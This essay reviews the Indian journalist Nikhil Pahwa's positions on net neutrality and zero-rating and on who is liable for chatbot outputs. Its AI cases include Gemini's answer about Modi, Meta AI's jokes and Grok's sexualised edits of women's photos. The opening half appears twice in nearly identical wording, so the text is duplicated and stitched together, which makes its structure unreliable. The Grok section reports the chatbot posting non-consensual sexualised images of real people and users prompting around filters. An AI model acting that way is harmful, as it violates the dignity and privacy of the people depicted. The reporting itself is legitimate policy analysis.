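# Nikhil Pahwa's public positions on AI regulation, platforms and copyright in India

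## Who is Nikhil Pahwa, and what did he argue in the net neutrality campaign?

Nikhil Pahwa (born 1981) is an Indian journalist who writes about technology and the law around it. In June 2008 he founded MediaNama, a news site about India's internet and telecom businesses and their regulation, which he still edits. He is best known for leading SaveTheInternet.in, a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, in 2015. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking, slowing or pricing it by source. The campaign ended in February 2016 with a regulation that barred Facebook's free internet service from India.

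Later in 2016 he and other volunteers from the campaign founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi that goes to court over censorship, surveillance and internet shutdowns. He reportedly resigned in 2018, the year it first took on staff, so its later positions are not necessarily his. The biography on his own site mentions the founding but no departure. He told Mishra (2018), in *Nikhil Pahwa on fighting India's internet battles, being an angry young man*, "My mission is to build an internet ecosystem which is open, fair and competitive."

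Pahwa now works mostly on AI, and he sells part of that work. The publishing platform Ghost lists his newsletter's subject as "The world after AI" in *Reasoned by Nikhil Pahwa*. On his own site, he describes himself as a speaker, entrepreneur, journalist and investor. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he offers private briefings to company leaders and workshops for professionals. He describes two past briefings, one on classifieds for "a large, listed Indian technology company" and one on digital commerce for a large payments company, but names neither company. A longer biography lists his investments in PowerGummies, VanityWagon and a start-up he doesn't identify. As a publisher, MediaNama also has an interest in what AI companies pay for text. Nothing here suggests that a client has changed his views, but readers can't check whether a policy he writes about affects his unnamed clients.

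### The legal terms

Two public bodies matter most. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) regulates telecom companies and their tariffs. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes rules for online platforms and AI.

In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that stores or transmits information for others, such as an internet provider, a social network or an online marketplace. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act conditionally shields intermediaries from liability for what others post, a protection known as safe harbour. The IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021 and has since amended, list the duties an intermediary must meet to keep this protection.

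In "The Future of the Internet", an episode of the podcast *The Seen and the Unseen*, Pahwa traced safe harbour protection for online platforms to the arrest of Avnish Bajaj, who ran the marketplace that later became eBay India. Police had arrested Bajaj because a user listed a pornographic CD for sale on the site. Pahwa said he supports the protection and expects governments to gradually weaken it, but he also complained that large platforms bear more responsibility than anyone can hold them to. He has since entered the dispute over whether a chatbot such as xAI's Grok can claim safe harbour.

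Under copyright law, by contrast, anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs the owner's permission unless the use counts as fair dealing. Section 52 of the Copyright Act lists the exempt uses, which include private research, criticism and the reporting of current events.

### From internet calls to a national rule

The fight began in December 2014, when Airtel, one of India's largest mobile operators, announced that calls over apps such as Skype and Viber would no longer count towards a customer's data pack and would cost extra. Global Voices Advox's *Indians Plead for #NetNeutrality as Airtel Raises Data Charges* (2014) gave the rates as 4 paise for every 10 kilobytes on 3G and 10 paise on 2G, or roughly 4,000 and 10,000 rupees a gigabyte. Airtel then offered a pack of 75 megabytes for 75 rupees, which drew more ridicule. Firstpost's *Airtel makes a U-turn* (2014) reported that the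 company dropped the plan on 29 December. TRAI's chairman said that the scheme went against net neutrality but was not illegal, because India had no net neutrality law.

TRAI opened a consultation on 27 March 2015. It asked the public 20 questions in a document that ran to 110 pages, by the journalist Amrita Madhukalya's count, and allowed four weeks for answers. Freedom House (2015) called the language confusing and noted that many people suspected TRAI had made it so on purpose. Pahwa thought the consultation paper treated zero-rating as settled. Zero-rating means letting customers use chosen sites or apps without data charges while charging for the rest of the internet. TRAI was asking when and how operators should do this, but Pahwa wanted to know whether they should do it at all.

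Pahwa was "in a state of panic," he told Waging Nonviolence (*How India saved the Internet*, 2016). Days earlier, he and other activists had won a Supreme Court case against section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which police had used to arrest people for offensive posts. He called Apar Gupta, a lawyer from that case. Amba Kak, who had studied zero-rating at Oxford, joined them, and Kiran Jonnalagadda, who ran a group for programmers, built the campaign's website.

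SaveTheInternet.in went live on 11 April 2015. That day All India Bakchod, a comedy group with a large YouTube following, released a video explaining net neutrality and sending viewers to the site. Pahwa had approached the group after seeing what the comedian John Oliver had done for the same cause in the United States. The site opened a draft reply to TRAI in the visitor's email program, and the organisers encouraged people to rewrite it before sending. Madhukalya reported over 800,000 emails five days before the 24 April deadline. The usual figure for the total by the deadline is 1.1 million, while *Will India Win Net Neutrality Battle?* puts it above 1.2 million.

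By then the campaign opposed two commercial services. Airtel Zero, announced that April, let companies pay Airtel so that customers could use their apps without data charges. Facebook's Internet.org, launched in India in February with the operator Reliance Communications, gave phone users free access to a small set of sites. Facebook renamed it Free Basics in September.

TRAI opened a second consultation on 9 December 2015, specifically on whether operators could charge different prices for data depending on the website. Pahwa thought this consultation paper was far more objective than the first. Facebook bought newspaper spreads and billboards and prompted its users to write in support of "digital equality". According to Waging Nonviolence, the company claimed more than 16 million responses and TRAI accepted 1.6 million. TRAI's memorandum does not include this breakdown and records only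 that most individual comments failed to address the questions asked. TRAI's chairman said that consultation papers are not opinion polls, which is a reason to be careful about attributing the outcome to the number of responses either side gathered.

TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016), issued on 8 February 2016, bars operators from charging different rates for data according to the content a customer uses, and from signing a contract with anyone that has the same effect. Because Facebook was not an operator, Free Basics fell under the ban on contracts. The fine is 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million. Operators may still cut prices for emergency services or in a grave public emergency, and may set any price on closed networks that don't connect to the internet. They may also give data away, provided the customer can use it on the entire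 internet.

That regulation covered only prices. In July 2018 the Department of Telecommunications approved TRAI's wider recommendations, which bar operators from discriminating between kinds of data in any way. Operators that break the rules can lose their licences. Specialised services such as remote surgery and driverless vehicles are exempt.

### The case against zero-rating

Pahwa started from the fact that someone has to choose which sites are free. He wrote on Twitter that zero-rating lets operators play kingmaker. On Free Basics, Facebook and Reliance made the choice. He told The Week that they "reserve the right to reject applications from websites and apps" and to impose technical guidelines. Services that competed with the operator's own could not join. He gave the example of Chennairains.org, which volunteers had set up in response to a crisis. It would have needed Facebook's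 permission to reach people on Free Basics, and getting that permission would have taken time.

Operators objected that this fear was imaginary. MediaNama's best evidence against them came from Rajesh Jain, whose company ran a free text-message alert service called MyToday. MediaNama (2015; the date should be 2016, since the text discusses the February 2016 ban) quoted him in a filing to the regulator. Jain wrote in 2009 that Vodafone, which sold its own alerts, had blocked his after they reached 3.8 million subscribers, and would talk only if he first closed the free service. Blocking is cruder than a discount, but the case does show that an operator with a rival product had used its control of the network against a competitor.

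Pahwa also argued that users who get some sites free and must pay for others will mostly stay with the free ones. "If there are 100 or 1,000 sites on Free Basics," he told WIRED in *A real-life David and Goliath*, most people would never leave to explore the open web. Companies outside the free set would then lose potential customers, who would never learn that those companies exist.

MediaNama's *Splitting India's Internet into many Internets* (2015) applies this argument to Airtel Zero. The reprints carry no byline. The writer uses the first person and discloses having helped raise awareness of the issue, which fits Pahwa, but it is safer to treat the article as the position of the site he edited. The article compares Flipkart, an online shop that had raised $1.9 billion the year before, with DailyObjects, a smaller one that may not be able to afford to be free on Airtel, as Flipkart can.

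Suppose, for illustration, that a visit to a shopping app uses 20 megabytes and data costs 25 paise a megabyte. A shopper would pay 5 rupees to visit DailyObjects but nothing to visit Flipkart, which pays Airtel for its visitors' data. DailyObjects could pay Airtel the 5 rupees itself, but if one visit in fifty ends in a sale, it would spend 250 rupees on data for every order. Flipkart has investors' money to cover the loss, and if more of its visitors buy because they already know the name, it pays less per order. If DailyObjects doesn't pay, a shopper with no data balance can't reach it at all. The article adds that MediaNama itself began with 500 rupees for a domain name and 500 a month for hosting, which left no money for a deal with Airtel, let alone with each of the 13 operators the article counted.

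Airtel answered that the payments were a marketing expense, open to every company on the same terms, and proposed that operators publish their rates to prevent favouritism. If that worked, data charges would be one more cost that favours firms with money, much like advertising, which nobody proposes to ban. MediaNama replied that Airtel had never published its rates despite repeated requests, and that being allowed to apply did not guarantee a listing. Its better point, which I think is decisive for very small services, was that having to negotiate is itself a burden. A student can put a new app on the open internet without asking anyone.

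## Who is Nikhil Pahwa, and what did he argue in the net neutrality campaign?

Nikhil Pahwa (born 1981) is an Indian journalist who writes about technology and technology law. In June 2008 he founded MediaNama, a news site about India's internet and telecom businesses and their regulation by the government, and he still edits it. He became known for SaveTheInternet.in, the volunteer campaign he led in 2015 for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking, slowing or pricing it by source. The campaign ended in February 2016 with a regulation that shut Facebook's free internet service out of India.

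Later in 2016 he and other volunteers from the campaign founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi that goes to court over censorship, surveillance and internet shutdowns. He reportedly resigned in 2018, the year it first hired staff, so it would be a mistake to read the foundation's later positions as his. The biography on his own site mentions the founding but not a departure. He told Mishra (2018), in *Nikhil Pahwa on fighting India's internet battles, being an angry young man*, that he wanted to help make the internet "open, fair and competitive".

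Pahwa's current work centres on AI and includes paid services. *Reasoned by Nikhil Pahwa*, the entry for his newsletter on the publishing platform Ghost, gives the newsletter's subject as "The world after AI". On his own site he describes himself as a speaker, entrepreneur, journalist and investor. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he offers private briefings to company leaders and workshops for professionals. He describes two past briefings, one on classifieds for "a large, listed Indian technology company" and one on digital commerce for a large payments company, but names neither client. In a longer biography he also lists investments in PowerGummies, VanityWagon and a start-up he doesn't identify. As a publisher, MediaNama has an interest in what AI companies pay for text. Nothing here suggests that a client has changed his views, but readers can't check whether a policy he writes about affects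 his unnamed clients.

### The legal terms

The two most important public bodies are the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which regulates telecom companies and their tariffs, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which makes rules for online platforms and AI.

In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that stores or transmits information for others, such as an internet provider, a social network or an online marketplace. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, which is conditional protection from liability for what others post. The IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021 and has since amended, list the duties an intermediary must fulfil to keep this protection.

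On *The Future of the Internet*, an episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, Pahwa traced safe harbour protection to the arrest of Avnish Bajaj, who ran the marketplace that later became eBay India. Police had arrested Bajaj because a user put a pornographic CD up for sale on the site. Pahwa said that he supports the protection and expects it to erode gradually, though he also complained that nobody can hold large platforms accountable for harms they are responsible for. He has since entered the dispute over whether a chatbot such as xAI's Grok can claim safe harbour.

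Copyright starts from the opposite default. Anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs the owner's permission, unless the use counts as fair dealing. Section 52 of the Copyright Act lists these exceptions, which include private research, criticism and the reporting of current events.

### From internet calls to a national rule

The fight began in December 2014, when Airtel, a large mobile operator, announced that calls over apps such as Skype and Viber would no longer count towards a customer's data pack and would cost extra. Global Voices Advox's *Indians Plead for #NetNeutrality as Airtel Raises Data Charges* (2014) gave the rates as 4 paise for every 10 kilobytes on 3G and 10 paise on 2G, which works out at roughly 4,000 and 10,000 rupees a gigabyte. Airtel then offered a pack of 75 megabytes for 75 rupees, which drew more ridicule. It dropped the plan on 29 December, as Firstpost's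 *Airtel makes a U-turn* (2014) reported. TRAI's chairman said that the scheme went against net neutrality but broke no law, because India had none on the subject.

TRAI opened a consultation on 27 March 2015 and gave the public four weeks to answer 20 questions. The document was 110 pages long, according to the journalist Amrita Madhukalya. Freedom House (2015) called the language confusing and noted that many people suspected TRAI had made it so on purpose. Pahwa read the paper as treating zero-rating as settled, meaning that operators could let customers use chosen sites or apps without data charges while charging for the rest of the internet. TRAI was asking when and how operators should do this, but he wanted to know whether they should do it at all.

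"I was in a state of panic," Pahwa told Waging Nonviolence (*How India saved the Internet*, 2016). Days earlier, he and other activists had won a Supreme Court case against section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which police had used to arrest people for offensive posts. He called Apar Gupta, a lawyer from that case. Amba Kak, who had studied zero-rating at Oxford, joined them, and Kiran Jonnalagadda, who had founded a group for programmers, built the website.

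SaveTheInternet.in went live on 11 April 2015. The same day, All India Bakchod, a comedy group with a large YouTube following, released a video explaining net neutrality and sending viewers to the site. Pahwa had approached the group after seeing what the comedian John Oliver had done for the same cause in the United States. The site opened a draft reply to TRAI in the visitor's email program, and the organisers encouraged people to rewrite it before sending. Madhukalya reported over 800,000 emails five days before the 24 April deadline. The usual figure for the total by the deadline is 1.1 million, but *Will India Win Net Neutrality Battle?* puts it above 1.2 million.

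By then the campaign had two commercial targets, Airtel Zero and Facebook's Internet.org. Airtel Zero, new that April, let companies pay Airtel so that customers could use their apps without data charges. Internet.org, which had launched in India in February with the operator Reliance Communications, gave phone users free access to a small set of sites. Facebook renamed it Free Basics in September.

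TRAI opened a second consultation on 9 December 2015, specifically on whether operators should be allowed to charge different data prices for different websites. *Will India Win Net Neutrality Battle?* reports that Pahwa thought this consultation paper was far more objective than the first. Facebook bought newspaper spreads and billboards and prompted its users to write in support of "digital equality". According to Waging Nonviolence, the company claimed more than 16 million responses and TRAI accepted 1.6 million. TRAI's memorandum does not include this breakdown and says only that most individual comments did not address the consultation questions. TRAI's chairman said that consultation papers are not opinion polls, which is a reason to be careful about attributing the outcome to the number of responses from either side.

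On 8 February 2016, TRAI issued the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, which bar operators from charging different rates for data according to the content a customer uses, or signing a contract with anyone that has the same effect. The ban on such contracts covered Free Basics, since Facebook was not itself an operator. The fine is 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million. Operators may still cut prices for emergency services or in a grave public emergency, and may set any price on closed networks that don't use the internet. They may also give data away, provided the customer can use it on the entire internet.

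That regulation covered only prices. In July 2018 the Department of Telecommunications approved TRAI's wider recommendations, which forbid operators to discriminate in any way between kinds of data. Operators that break the rules can lose their licences. Specialised services such as remote surgery and driverless vehicles are exempt.

### The case against zero-rating

Pahwa started from the fact that someone has to choose which sites are free. On Free Basics, Facebook and Reliance made that choice. He told The Week that they "reserve the right to reject applications from websites and apps" and to impose technical guidelines. Services that competed with the operator's own could not join. He gave the example of Chennairains.org, a crisis-response effort run by ordinary citizens. To reach people on Free Basics, it would have needed Facebook's permission, which would have taken time. *Facebook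 Free Basics vs Net Neutrality* reported that he said on Twitter that zero-rating lets operators play kingmaker.

Operators called this fear imaginary. MediaNama's best evidence against them dates from 2009. In a filing to the regulator, MediaNama (2015; the date should be 2016, since the text discusses the February 2016 ban) quoted Rajesh Jain, whose company ran free text-message alerts called MyToday. Jain wrote that Vodafone, which sold alerts of its own, had blocked his after they reached 3.8 million subscribers, and would talk only if he first closed the service. Blocking is cruder than a discount, but the case shows an operator using its control of the network against a competitor.

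Pahwa also argued that users who get some sites free and must pay for others will mostly stay with the free ones. He told WIRED, in *A real-life David and Goliath*, that most people would never leave Free Basics to explore the open web, whether it held 100 sites or 1,000. Companies outside the free set would then lose potential customers, who would never learn that they exist.

MediaNama's *Splitting India's Internet into many Internets* (2015) applies this argument to Airtel Zero. The reprints carry no byline. The writer uses the first person and discloses having helped raise awareness of the issue, which fits Pahwa, but it is safer to treat the article as the position of the site he edited. It compares Flipkart, an online shop that had raised $1.9 billion the year before and can afford to be free on Airtel, with DailyObjects, a smaller shop that perhaps cannot.

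Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a visit to a shopping app uses 20 megabytes and data costs 25 paise a megabyte. A visit to DailyObjects costs the shopper 5 rupees, while a visit to Flipkart is free because Flipkart pays for the data. DailyObjects could pay Airtel the 5 rupees too, but if one visit in fifty ends in a sale, it would spend 250 rupees on data for every order. Flipkart has investors' money to cover the loss, and if more of its visitors buy because they already know the name, it pays less per order. If DailyObjects doesn't pay, a shopper with no data balance can't reach it at all. The article adds that MediaNama began with 500 rupees for a domain name and 500 rupees a month for hosting, a budget too small for a deal with Airtel, let alone with each of the 13 operators the article counted.

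Airtel called the payments a marketing expense, said the platform was open to every company on equal terms, and proposed that operators publish their rates. If that worked, data charges would favour firms with money much as advertising does, and nobody proposes to ban advertising. MediaNama replied that Airtel had never published its rates despite repeated requests, and that being allowed to apply did not guarantee a listing. Its better point, and probably the decisive one for very small services, was that having to negotiate at all is a burden, since a student with a new app can put it on the open internet without asking anyone. TRAI also doubted that disclosure would solve the problem, though its reason was that people can judge internet access only after using it, so a published tariff is little help to a first-time user.

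Pahwa's last argument was about users rather than companies. He told Waging Nonviolence that Free Basics "would convert users who are both creators and consumers into simply consumers." In its 2016 filing, MediaNama extended the objection to platforms that offer free access to sites but aren't owned by an operator. It asked TRAI only to control how operators release data to online platforms, not to manage the platforms themselves.

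### Is some access better than none?

Facebook's simple defence persuaded many people. In *Mark Zuckerberg on "Net Neutrality" ... and Facebook's approach to it*, Zuckerberg (2015) wrote that for someone who can't afford to connect "it is always better to have some access than none at all". He said that Internet.org didn't block or slow other services and that any operator could join. In *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, published that December, Zuckerberg (2015) compared the service to a public library, which does good even though it doesn't hold every book.

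Pahwa replied in the same newspaper, the Times of India, that the choice was not between Free Basics and nothing. Global Voices Advox's *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's Free Basics App* (2015) quotes his examples of alternatives. Aircel, an Indian operator, gave new customers three months of free access to the full internet at a slow 64 kilobits per second. Grameenphone in Bangladesh gave data to people who watched an advertisement, and Orange in Africa gave 500 megabytes with a $37 handset. Fortune (2015) quotes him as writing that Facebook was "rejecting the option of giving the poor free access to the open" internet. He also expected India to have 500 million users by the end of 2017 and, in an article quoted by The Hans India (2015), wrote that what mattered was the kind of internet they would get.

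The examples prove that neutral free data is possible, but not that anyone would have paid for it on the scale of Free Basics. Aircel's offer ran out after three months and Orange's required a purchase; only Grameenphone's resembles an ongoing free service. Facebook had less reason to back a scheme that didn't include Facebook.

Whether Free Basics would lead people to the full internet depended largely on why they were offline. Michael Buckley, a Facebook vice-president, told Waging Nonviolence that a taste of Free Basics would persuade a family to spend part of its $11 monthly telecom budget on full access. This assumes that people were offline because they saw no reason to pay, and that a free sample would give them one. TRAI accepted that cheap partial access might bring people online, but doubted that they would move on to the full internet. If cost was keeping them offline, it was unclear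 how they would later afford full access. TRAI also worried that, in a country where most people had yet to connect, operators would shape what newcomers knew about the world.

The evidence each side offered after the ban doesn't settle the matter. Vota (2016), a critic of the campaign, called the ban a pyrrhic victory for India's "digital elite" and said that no country connecting millions of poor people had ever practised this kind of net neutrality. Airtel told TRAI that the ban had slowed growth in data use. MediaNama countered that Airtel's mobile broadband users had risen 80 per cent in a year, from 19.71 million to 35.46 million. But those figures are for the quarter in which the ban took effect, when it was less than two months old and customers could still use packs they had already bought. Reliance Jio was also preparing to sell fast, cheap data, so growth after that quarter can't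 be attributed to the ban alone. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist who had advised the campaign, cites European evidence that banning zero-rating pushes operators to lower their prices (Columbia University, *Vishal Misra*).

In its filing, MediaNama doubted that anyone could measure the main harm, since nobody can count the start-ups that never began because an operator had made a rival free. It argued that the regulator should therefore decide on principle. The point about missing data is fair, but it also means that no result could count against the claim. MediaNama did suggest a partial test, in which operators would publish how Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter grew while zero-rated, compared with rivals such as WeChat and Line that customers had to pay to reach.

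## Who does he think should answer for what an AI system says?

Safe harbour is based on the idea that a website carries what other people write. A chatbot generates its own answers and pictures, so it is unclear whether the company behind it is a carrier or a publisher. Pahwa gave his fullest answer in *Grok's AI Images of Women*, a January 2026 opinion piece for The Quint. The piece is about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into X, the social network xAI also owned.

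Around the end of 2025, X began letting users edit other people's photos with Grok. Within days, users were asking Grok to put people, most of them women, in swimsuits, and it was posting the results publicly. Fake images had troubled Indian celebrities for years. The singer Shreya Ghoshal, whom Pahwa had interviewed, spent more than a year and a half trying to get morphed pictures of herself off the internet. Pahwa argued that the new feature let anyone make such images of anyone else.

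### From a private answer to a public post

His argument depends on a distinction he drew two years earlier. In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and posted the answer on X. According to Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*, Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of policies that some experts characterised as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister, said the answer broke the IT Rules. Mukherji reported in *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India* that an academic wanted "heavy intervention" by the government.

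Pahwa told Scroll.in that a conversation with a chatbot is private, and that the law should treat the chatbot differently from the person who shares a screenshot. "The chatbot did not make the information public," he said. He also warned that making a developer liable for an answer to one user would hold back publicly usable AI in India.

He was less sure who should be liable instead. In July 2024 the hashtag #ShameOnMetaAI trended because Meta's assistant had produced jokes about the Hindu gods Ram and Vishnu. Some people complained that it refused to joke about the Prophet Mohammed, while others had screenshots of it doing so. In *About offensive AI outputs* (2024), Pahwa explained that a chatbot generates a new joke each time, based on probabilities, rather than fetching one from a database, and tries to give users what they seem to want. The user's wording therefore shapes the result,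 and the company can offer "no guarantees". He left open whether the developer, the user or whoever publishes the screenshot should be responsible.

In the Quint article, Pahwa argues that an answer in a private chat is not a publication, and that a user who posts it becomes its publisher. But Grok itself posts its pictures on X, so he treats the company behind it as the publisher. Safe harbour covers only other people's posts, so the company can't claim it. X's terms of service place sole responsibility on whoever "posted, generated, inputted, or created" the content, but Pahwa replies that a company's terms cannot override the law. He doesn't excuse the user, but he argues that liability can't rest with the user alone.

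### One picture in three settings

On Pahwa's account, responsibility for an AI-generated picture depends on who publishes it. Suppose a man gives a chatbot a colleague's holiday photo and asks it to put her in a bikini. If the picture stays in his private chat, nobody has published it. If he downloads it and posts it on X, he is the publisher, and X can claim safe harbour as the host if it carries out its duties, which include acting on complaints about such pictures. If he instead makes the same request by tagging Grok in a reply to her post, Grok's account posts the same picture publicly under her photo, so xAI is the publisher and loses safe harbour.

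This scheme is weakest on private chats. In defamation law, a statement generally counts as published once one person other than its target receives it, so a chatbot that tells a user his neighbour is a thief may already have published the claim. A Munich court has moved in that direction, ruling on 9 June, subject to appeal, that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*. ORF Middle East reads the ruling as distinguishing a list of links, which may stay protected, from a factual claim that the company's own system generated. Google's summaries are closer to publication than a chat is, because anyone who searches can see them, but the court's reasoning depends on who produced the words.

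Pahwa's publication test suits an opinion about a prime minister much better than it suits a fake nude. Deshpande and Anam (2026), in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India’s Response to the Grok Debacle*, argue that the main violation is creating an intimate image without the person's consent. They work for the Internet Freedom Foundation, which Pahwa helped to found. By their standard, the man has wronged his colleague before anyone else sees the picture. Pahwa also writes that "consent should never be optional", but his test doesn't depend on consent. It would not cover an app that makes fake nudes of women in private chats and leaves the posting to its customers.

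### Is Grok's company an intermediary?

Pahwa has a good legal case on the public posts. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images* explains that section 79's protection for intermediaries presumes that the company does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content. The statutory definition of an intermediary, which the senior advocate Madhavi Divan quotes in *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok*, includes anyone who "provides any service with respect to that record" for someone else. X could say that Grok provides such a service when a user gives it a photo, but it would still have to meet section 79's conditions.

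X can argue that the user initiates the post, but Grok plainly modifies the photo. X's best precedent is probably the 2016 MySpace case, in which the Delhi High Court accepted that the site did not lose its protection by automatically changing the format of files. Grok changes more than the format when it replaces a woman's clothes in a photo.

A law-firm analysis on Mondaq comes close to Pahwa's conclusion. It argues that a platform building its own AI into its service may be a publisher or originator because it controls the choice of training data, the model's design and the filters. Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* reports that India's AI Governance Guidelines also recognise that safe harbour may not clearly apply when an AI system generates or modifies content. Perplexity, another company's chatbot that also answers users on X, is a harder case. On Pahwa's reasoning,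 Perplexity would presumably be the publisher and X only the host.

If a court agreed that xAI was the publisher, the company would lose safe harbour as a defence, but the woman in the picture would still need a law that forbids the picture. Pahwa accepts that in most countries a swimsuit image may not be illegal if it isn't pornographic, and he says only that Grok must be held responsible for *illegal* content.

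### The duty to make reasonable efforts

Pahwa's second ground is rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to keep certain material off their services, including content that is obscene, invades bodily privacy or harasses people on the basis of gender. He thinks gender harassment fits the Grok images best. He also calls them potentially obscene, but concedes that people may question whether an artificial image invades privacy. He argues that X did the opposite of making an effort, because it supplied the tool that made the images.

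Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at the firm Trilegal, read the rule differently during the Gemini dispute. He told Scroll.in that it covers only third-party information, which does not include a chatbot's own answers. If he is right, Pahwa's two grounds are in tension, because treating Grok's pictures as the company's own publication makes it less clear that a rule about hosting other people's content applies to them.

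A lawyer could still plead the two arguments as alternatives. X is either an intermediary that failed in its duty or a publisher that was never protected, so it has no safe harbour in either case. The wording of the rule also helps, because since 2023 it has required reasonable efforts by the intermediary itself as well as efforts to restrain its users.

### Can a company block what it cannot prevent?

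Pahwa writes that AI companies cannot prevent a model from generating outputs once they have trained it on certain data. A few paragraphs later, he faults X for not blocking the images by design, as Google did with its chatbot after the Modi dispute. The two claims are consistent if the first is about the model and the second is about the product built around it.

Samad Badech, a computer scientist at Habib University in Karachi, told Dawn that guardrails check both what goes into a system and what comes out. According to Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting*, xAI blamed a temporary "safeguard lapse", an explanation Badech did not find credible from a company of that size. X could have refused requests to undress a real person, or scanned the finished picture. It could also have stopped Grok from posting pictures at all, which would have worked even when the filters failed. In mid-January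 X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing, which suggests that it could have imposed this limit at launch.

Filters sometimes fail, and Pahwa had noted in his Meta AI post that people use prompts to get around restrictions. If, to use invented figures, users made 100,000 such requests a day and the filters stopped 99 per cent of them, Grok would still post 1,000 pictures. X may well have met a duty to make reasonable efforts, but if it were treated as a publisher, it would have to answer for any of the 1,000 that broke the law.

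Pahwa uses both standards without choosing between them, though the choice would greatly affect how a company designs a chatbot. A duty of effort would push X to improve its filters, while publisher liability would probably push it to stop Grok from posting pictures of real people. His complaint that platforms let AI publish "without adequate checks and balances" sounds closer to the duty of effort.

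### The case for blaming the user

Musk says the user is responsible. Divan quotes him: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk also said that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Pahwa calls this a "smart sleight of hand" because it treats making a picture and uploading it as one act by one person, which leaves out Grok's role.

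Musk's view has some merit, because the user chooses the victim and asks for the picture, which would not exist without the request. xAI has acted on this view. The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that it sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, for allegedly breaking its terms of service by making and sharing such images. But Grok, unlike a pen, draws the picture and posts it under the victim's photo. Divan adds that the comparison weakens further when a company designs the tool to encourage certain content, and she points to Grok's "Spicy Mode", which reportedly allows sexualised images.

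The director of the Esya Centre, a technology-policy think tank, defended shared responsibility more carefully in *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, published by ThePrint in 2025 after a row over Grok's replies about Indian politicians. The director argues that a court should decide case by case whether speech is unlawful, because context and intent matter. A historian may ask a chatbot for examples of hate speech for a book, while someone else may use the same words to start a riot. The director also suggests that a company may deserve safe harbour when a skilled user gets around its guardrails.

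This argument is persuasive for political speech, and Pahwa's own defence of Gemini has much in common with it. Context matters less for the Grok pictures, since hardly any explanation would justify undressing a stranger in public. Pahwa objects that X may be slow to act on a user's complaint, and that the picture will have done its damage by then.

But people who go to court afterwards can sue the company instead of the user. Prokerala's *Two US states sue Musk companies over Grok sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer-protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies promoted sexualised image generation to attract users while assuring the public that safeguards were in place. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the states win, the threat of similar suits might make companies more careful before launch, which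 is what Pahwa wants.

### What the ministry, X and the courts did

MeitY wrote to X on 2 January 2026, alleging that the platform had failed in its duties and demanding a report within 72 hours. According to Supreme Court Observer, X admitted its mistake, removed content and suspended accounts. The ministry called the reply inadequate and asked X to explain how it would prevent such images in future, with details of Grok's data and filters. It warned that X could lose safe harbour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

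Pahwa thought the letter showed weakness. He wrote that the ministry was "pleading with X to follow the law" because the government avoids enforcing rules against powerful people such as Musk. Tech Policy Press' *India cautiously locks horns with X over Grok undressing controversy* gives this some support, noting that the ministry had often threatened platforms with the loss of safe harbour, but that this might be the first time under the new Trump administration that it had to confront a large American company with a politically connected owner. A government source quoted by Vinita Bhatia in Campaign India said the government was not keen on removing safe harbour provisions but was ready to take "a hard step".

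Deference to power doesn't explain everything, since the government was willing to confront Musk's company, X. In April 2026 it told the Delhi High Court that X was "liable to lose" safe harbour for failing to act against posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub, ThePrint reported. Pahwa also doesn't say in his article what enforcement he wanted. A ministry can assert that a platform has lost safe harbour, but a judge decides whether it has, after someone takes the company to court and it raises the protection as a defence.

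The courts have not yet clearly settled who is liable for what an AI system says. In *X Corp. v Union of India*, the Karnataka High Court held that a platform that fails to meet section 79's requirements on unlawful content could lose the section's protection. X's appeal was pending when Supreme Court Observer wrote about the case. The Calcutta High Court refused interim relief to IndiaMART, an online marketplace whose links ChatGPT had left out. Mohapatra's *Generative AI* discusses the IndiaMART case as a test of whether a chatbot is an intermediary or an originator, but the dispute was over a trademark, not harmful content.

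The government hasn't settled the matter either. On 29 July 2026 a junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that whether an AI service is an intermediary "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). His answer allows for Pahwa's distinction but doesn't adopt it. Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* describes a review of whether AI companies should have safe harbour protection under a proposed AI law. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. The paper was overdue in early December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

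### Photos that people have made public

Pahwa also blames India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. He writes that it "actively removes" protection against AI manipulation because it does not cover personal data that people put online themselves. Section 3 of the Act does contain this exemption, and gives the example of a woman who shares her personal data on social media while blogging. A company that takes her selfie from a public account would not need the consent that the Act otherwise requires.

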